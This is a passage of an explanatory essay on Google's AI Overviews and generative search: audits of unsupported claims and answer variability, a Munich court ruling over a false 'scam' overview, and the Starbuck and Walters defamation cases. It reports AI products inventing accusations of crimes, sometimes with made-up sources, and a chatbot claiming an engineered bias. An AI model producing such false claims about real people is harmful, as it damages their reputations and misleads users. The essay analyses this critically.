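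Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't make things up the way chatbots do, because they only show information that top web results support. The rocks answer fits this description because the model accurately repeated a claim from a web page. A user who followed a link to that page might have recognised the joke from the site's style or the rest of the article, but the AI Overview presented it as advice from Google.

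### How accurate are the answers now?

Google said in 2024 that its tests had found AI Overviews about as accurate as its older featured snippets, which quote a passage from one page, but it gave no figure. A more recent audit, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), compared the factual claims in AI Overviews with the pages they cited and found that one in nine lacked support there.

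If each overview made six claims, and each claim independently had a one in nine chance of lacking support, about half of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The real share is probably lower, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in answers to difficult queries.

The audit shows that the links are an unreliable guide to where the claims came from, and that a user who checks them will quite often find nothing to confirm what she has read. It doesn't measure how often AI Overviews mislead people. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training, and a supported claim can be false, like the advice to put glue on pizza, which a forum post supported.

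*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) also measured how much answers vary, using 60,000 responses from generative search engines. Two answers to the same prompt named different items first 32% of the time. An engine would produce this rate if it named one product first in 80% of its answers and a rival first in the other 20%, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When two items were close, repeating the prompt 25 times identified the leader only 60% of the time.

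The engines' searches and the sites they cited left most of this disagreement unexplained, so much of it may arise when the model writes the answer rather than when it looks for pages.

The cited pages change too. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries and compared the pages returned about two months apart. The overlap, meaning the share of all pages returned that appeared both times, was 45% for ordinary Google results and 18% for AI Overviews. If each list had ten pages, about six would be the same for ordinary results and about three for AI Overviews. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because the index and the retrieved pages can still change.

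*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that rewording a query slightly without altering its meaning changed the sources and then the text of the answer. AI Overviews also used more sources on phones (an average of 10.4) than on desktop computers (9.4).

The general content of the answers changes less than their sources do. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), apparently an earlier version of Kirsten's study, found that answers covered much the same topics two months later, though their sources had changed. An audit of generative search on Reddit, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), similarly found that repeated answers often used similar wording but different sources. So Google's engineers can probably predict what an answer will be about. They are much less able to predict a particular sentence, though a single sentence can damage somebody's reputation.

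### "Yes" to a question about a scam

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher's online shop followed by the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do about it.

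The publisher and a related company went to court, and on 28 May the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The first source Google had linked was a law firm's warning about a different business. It didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that business.

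The judges gave several reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement. The overview summarised and evaluated the results in its own words and structure, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also thought Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting their publishers, which it can't do when somebody complains that a linked page is untrue.

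They were also concerned that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the law firm hadn't accused these publishers of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it does with ordinary links, a false statement that took investigation to disprove could stay online with nobody responsible for it.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that people are generally responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. They added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

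Google's intentions made no difference to this result. Under the German rule the judges applied, a court can order someone to stop an infringement whether or not they were at fault, though German law normally requires fault for damages. Vetrugno's (2026) *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a comment on the ruling, describes the court's theory of liability as unusual, even though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

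The absence of a human author also mattered when the judges considered free speech. They classed some of the claims, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects strongly. But they gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing these opinions, because they came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. The opinions also rested on a false connection between the companies. The judges therefore treated the words as Google's for the purpose of stopping them, but hardly as Google's opinion. American courts that protected rankings as opinions had less reason to draw this distinction, because their cases involved real or alleged deliberate choices.

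The ruling's weakest point is its claim that only Google can influence the result, because publishers and forum users can do a lot to shape it. This matters most when an overview accurately summarises a false page. Two of the court's main reasons would then no longer apply, since Google would not have invented the claims and there would be someone else to sue. The judges would probably still hold Google responsible, because some of the claims in this case may have come from customers' reviews, and they held that Google had adopted those by rewording them. This is reasonable, since a newspaper that repeats a libel in its own words can't usually escape liability by naming its source, but it would make Google answerable for many mistakes that other people made first.

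Google told The Decoder that it designs the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It defended its results in much the same way in 2016, when the top result for a question about the Holocaust was a denier's page, but that page was already on the web. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not yet final.

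### Who at Google has to know?

American law gives much more weight to the state of mind of the people at the company. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove this about the people responsible for publishing the statement. It is hard to say who those people are when software composed the statement a second before a user read it.

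Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements generated by Google's AI products, including accusations of rape and claims that he had a criminal conviction and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the products invented these claims and, in some cases, their sources. The lawsuit concerns Google's chatbots and related AI tools, and the judge did not examine AI Overviews separately.

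In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. At this stage she had to decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, not whether any of the allegations were true. For the purposes of its motion, Google had agreed to assume that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and it did not argue there that section 230 protected the company.

Starbuck's best evidence is that he warned the company. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee exchanged emails with him. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Google objected that lawyers are not the engineers in charge of its AI. Adams replied that there was very little case law on who counts as responsible when an AI system produces the words, and that the legal department might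 count, since running such a product is a team effort.

Starbuck also relies on what the AI told him about itself. According to his complaint, it admitted to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike, and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he wants the court to believe the AI on these points while he argues that it constantly gets the facts wrong. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The AI's statements about itself are still very weak evidence, because a language model generates sentences about its own design in the same way it generates sentences about Starbuck. Google's own engineers would struggle to find a political bias by examining the numbers inside the model.

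Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invents things, but he lost. According to Adams, the court found that OpenAI had shown the journalist warnings about accuracy, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the claim, and that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

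The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Georgia judge had evidence about the warnings and about what OpenAI knew, while Adams had only a complaint and refused to consider warnings it didn't mention. Starbuck could still lose for the same reasons as Walters. But his allegations are stronger in one respect. OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT made mistakes, whereas Google, if Starbuck is right, knew its products were making false accusations against him.

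Even that may not be enough. If Starbuck's letters complained about one invented crime and the model later produced another, Google would have known that another defamatory answer was likely, but not what it would accuse him of. When somebody complains about a link, the company can look at the page and decide whether to block its address. It can't block every sentence a model might generate about a person, although it could stop its products from answering questions about that person at all. Adams left open what Google could have done and whether failing to do it was reckless.

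The nurse would have an easier case than Starbuck because she is not a public figure. In Tennessee, whose law Google wanted Adams to apply, she could succeed by showing that Google had been negligent. In Munich, she could get an order against Google without showing fault.

But she would first have to prove that the answer had appeared. In Munich, Google did not accept that it had shown the disputed overviews, and the publishers relied on emails with copies attached and a printout of a later search. By the time of the ruling, the same search produced a text warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The judges issued the order anyway, because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. In 2024 Google had advised people who doubted a screenshot to run the search themselves. But repeated searches now often produce different answers,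 so getting a harmless answer later is poor evidence that the screenshot was fake.
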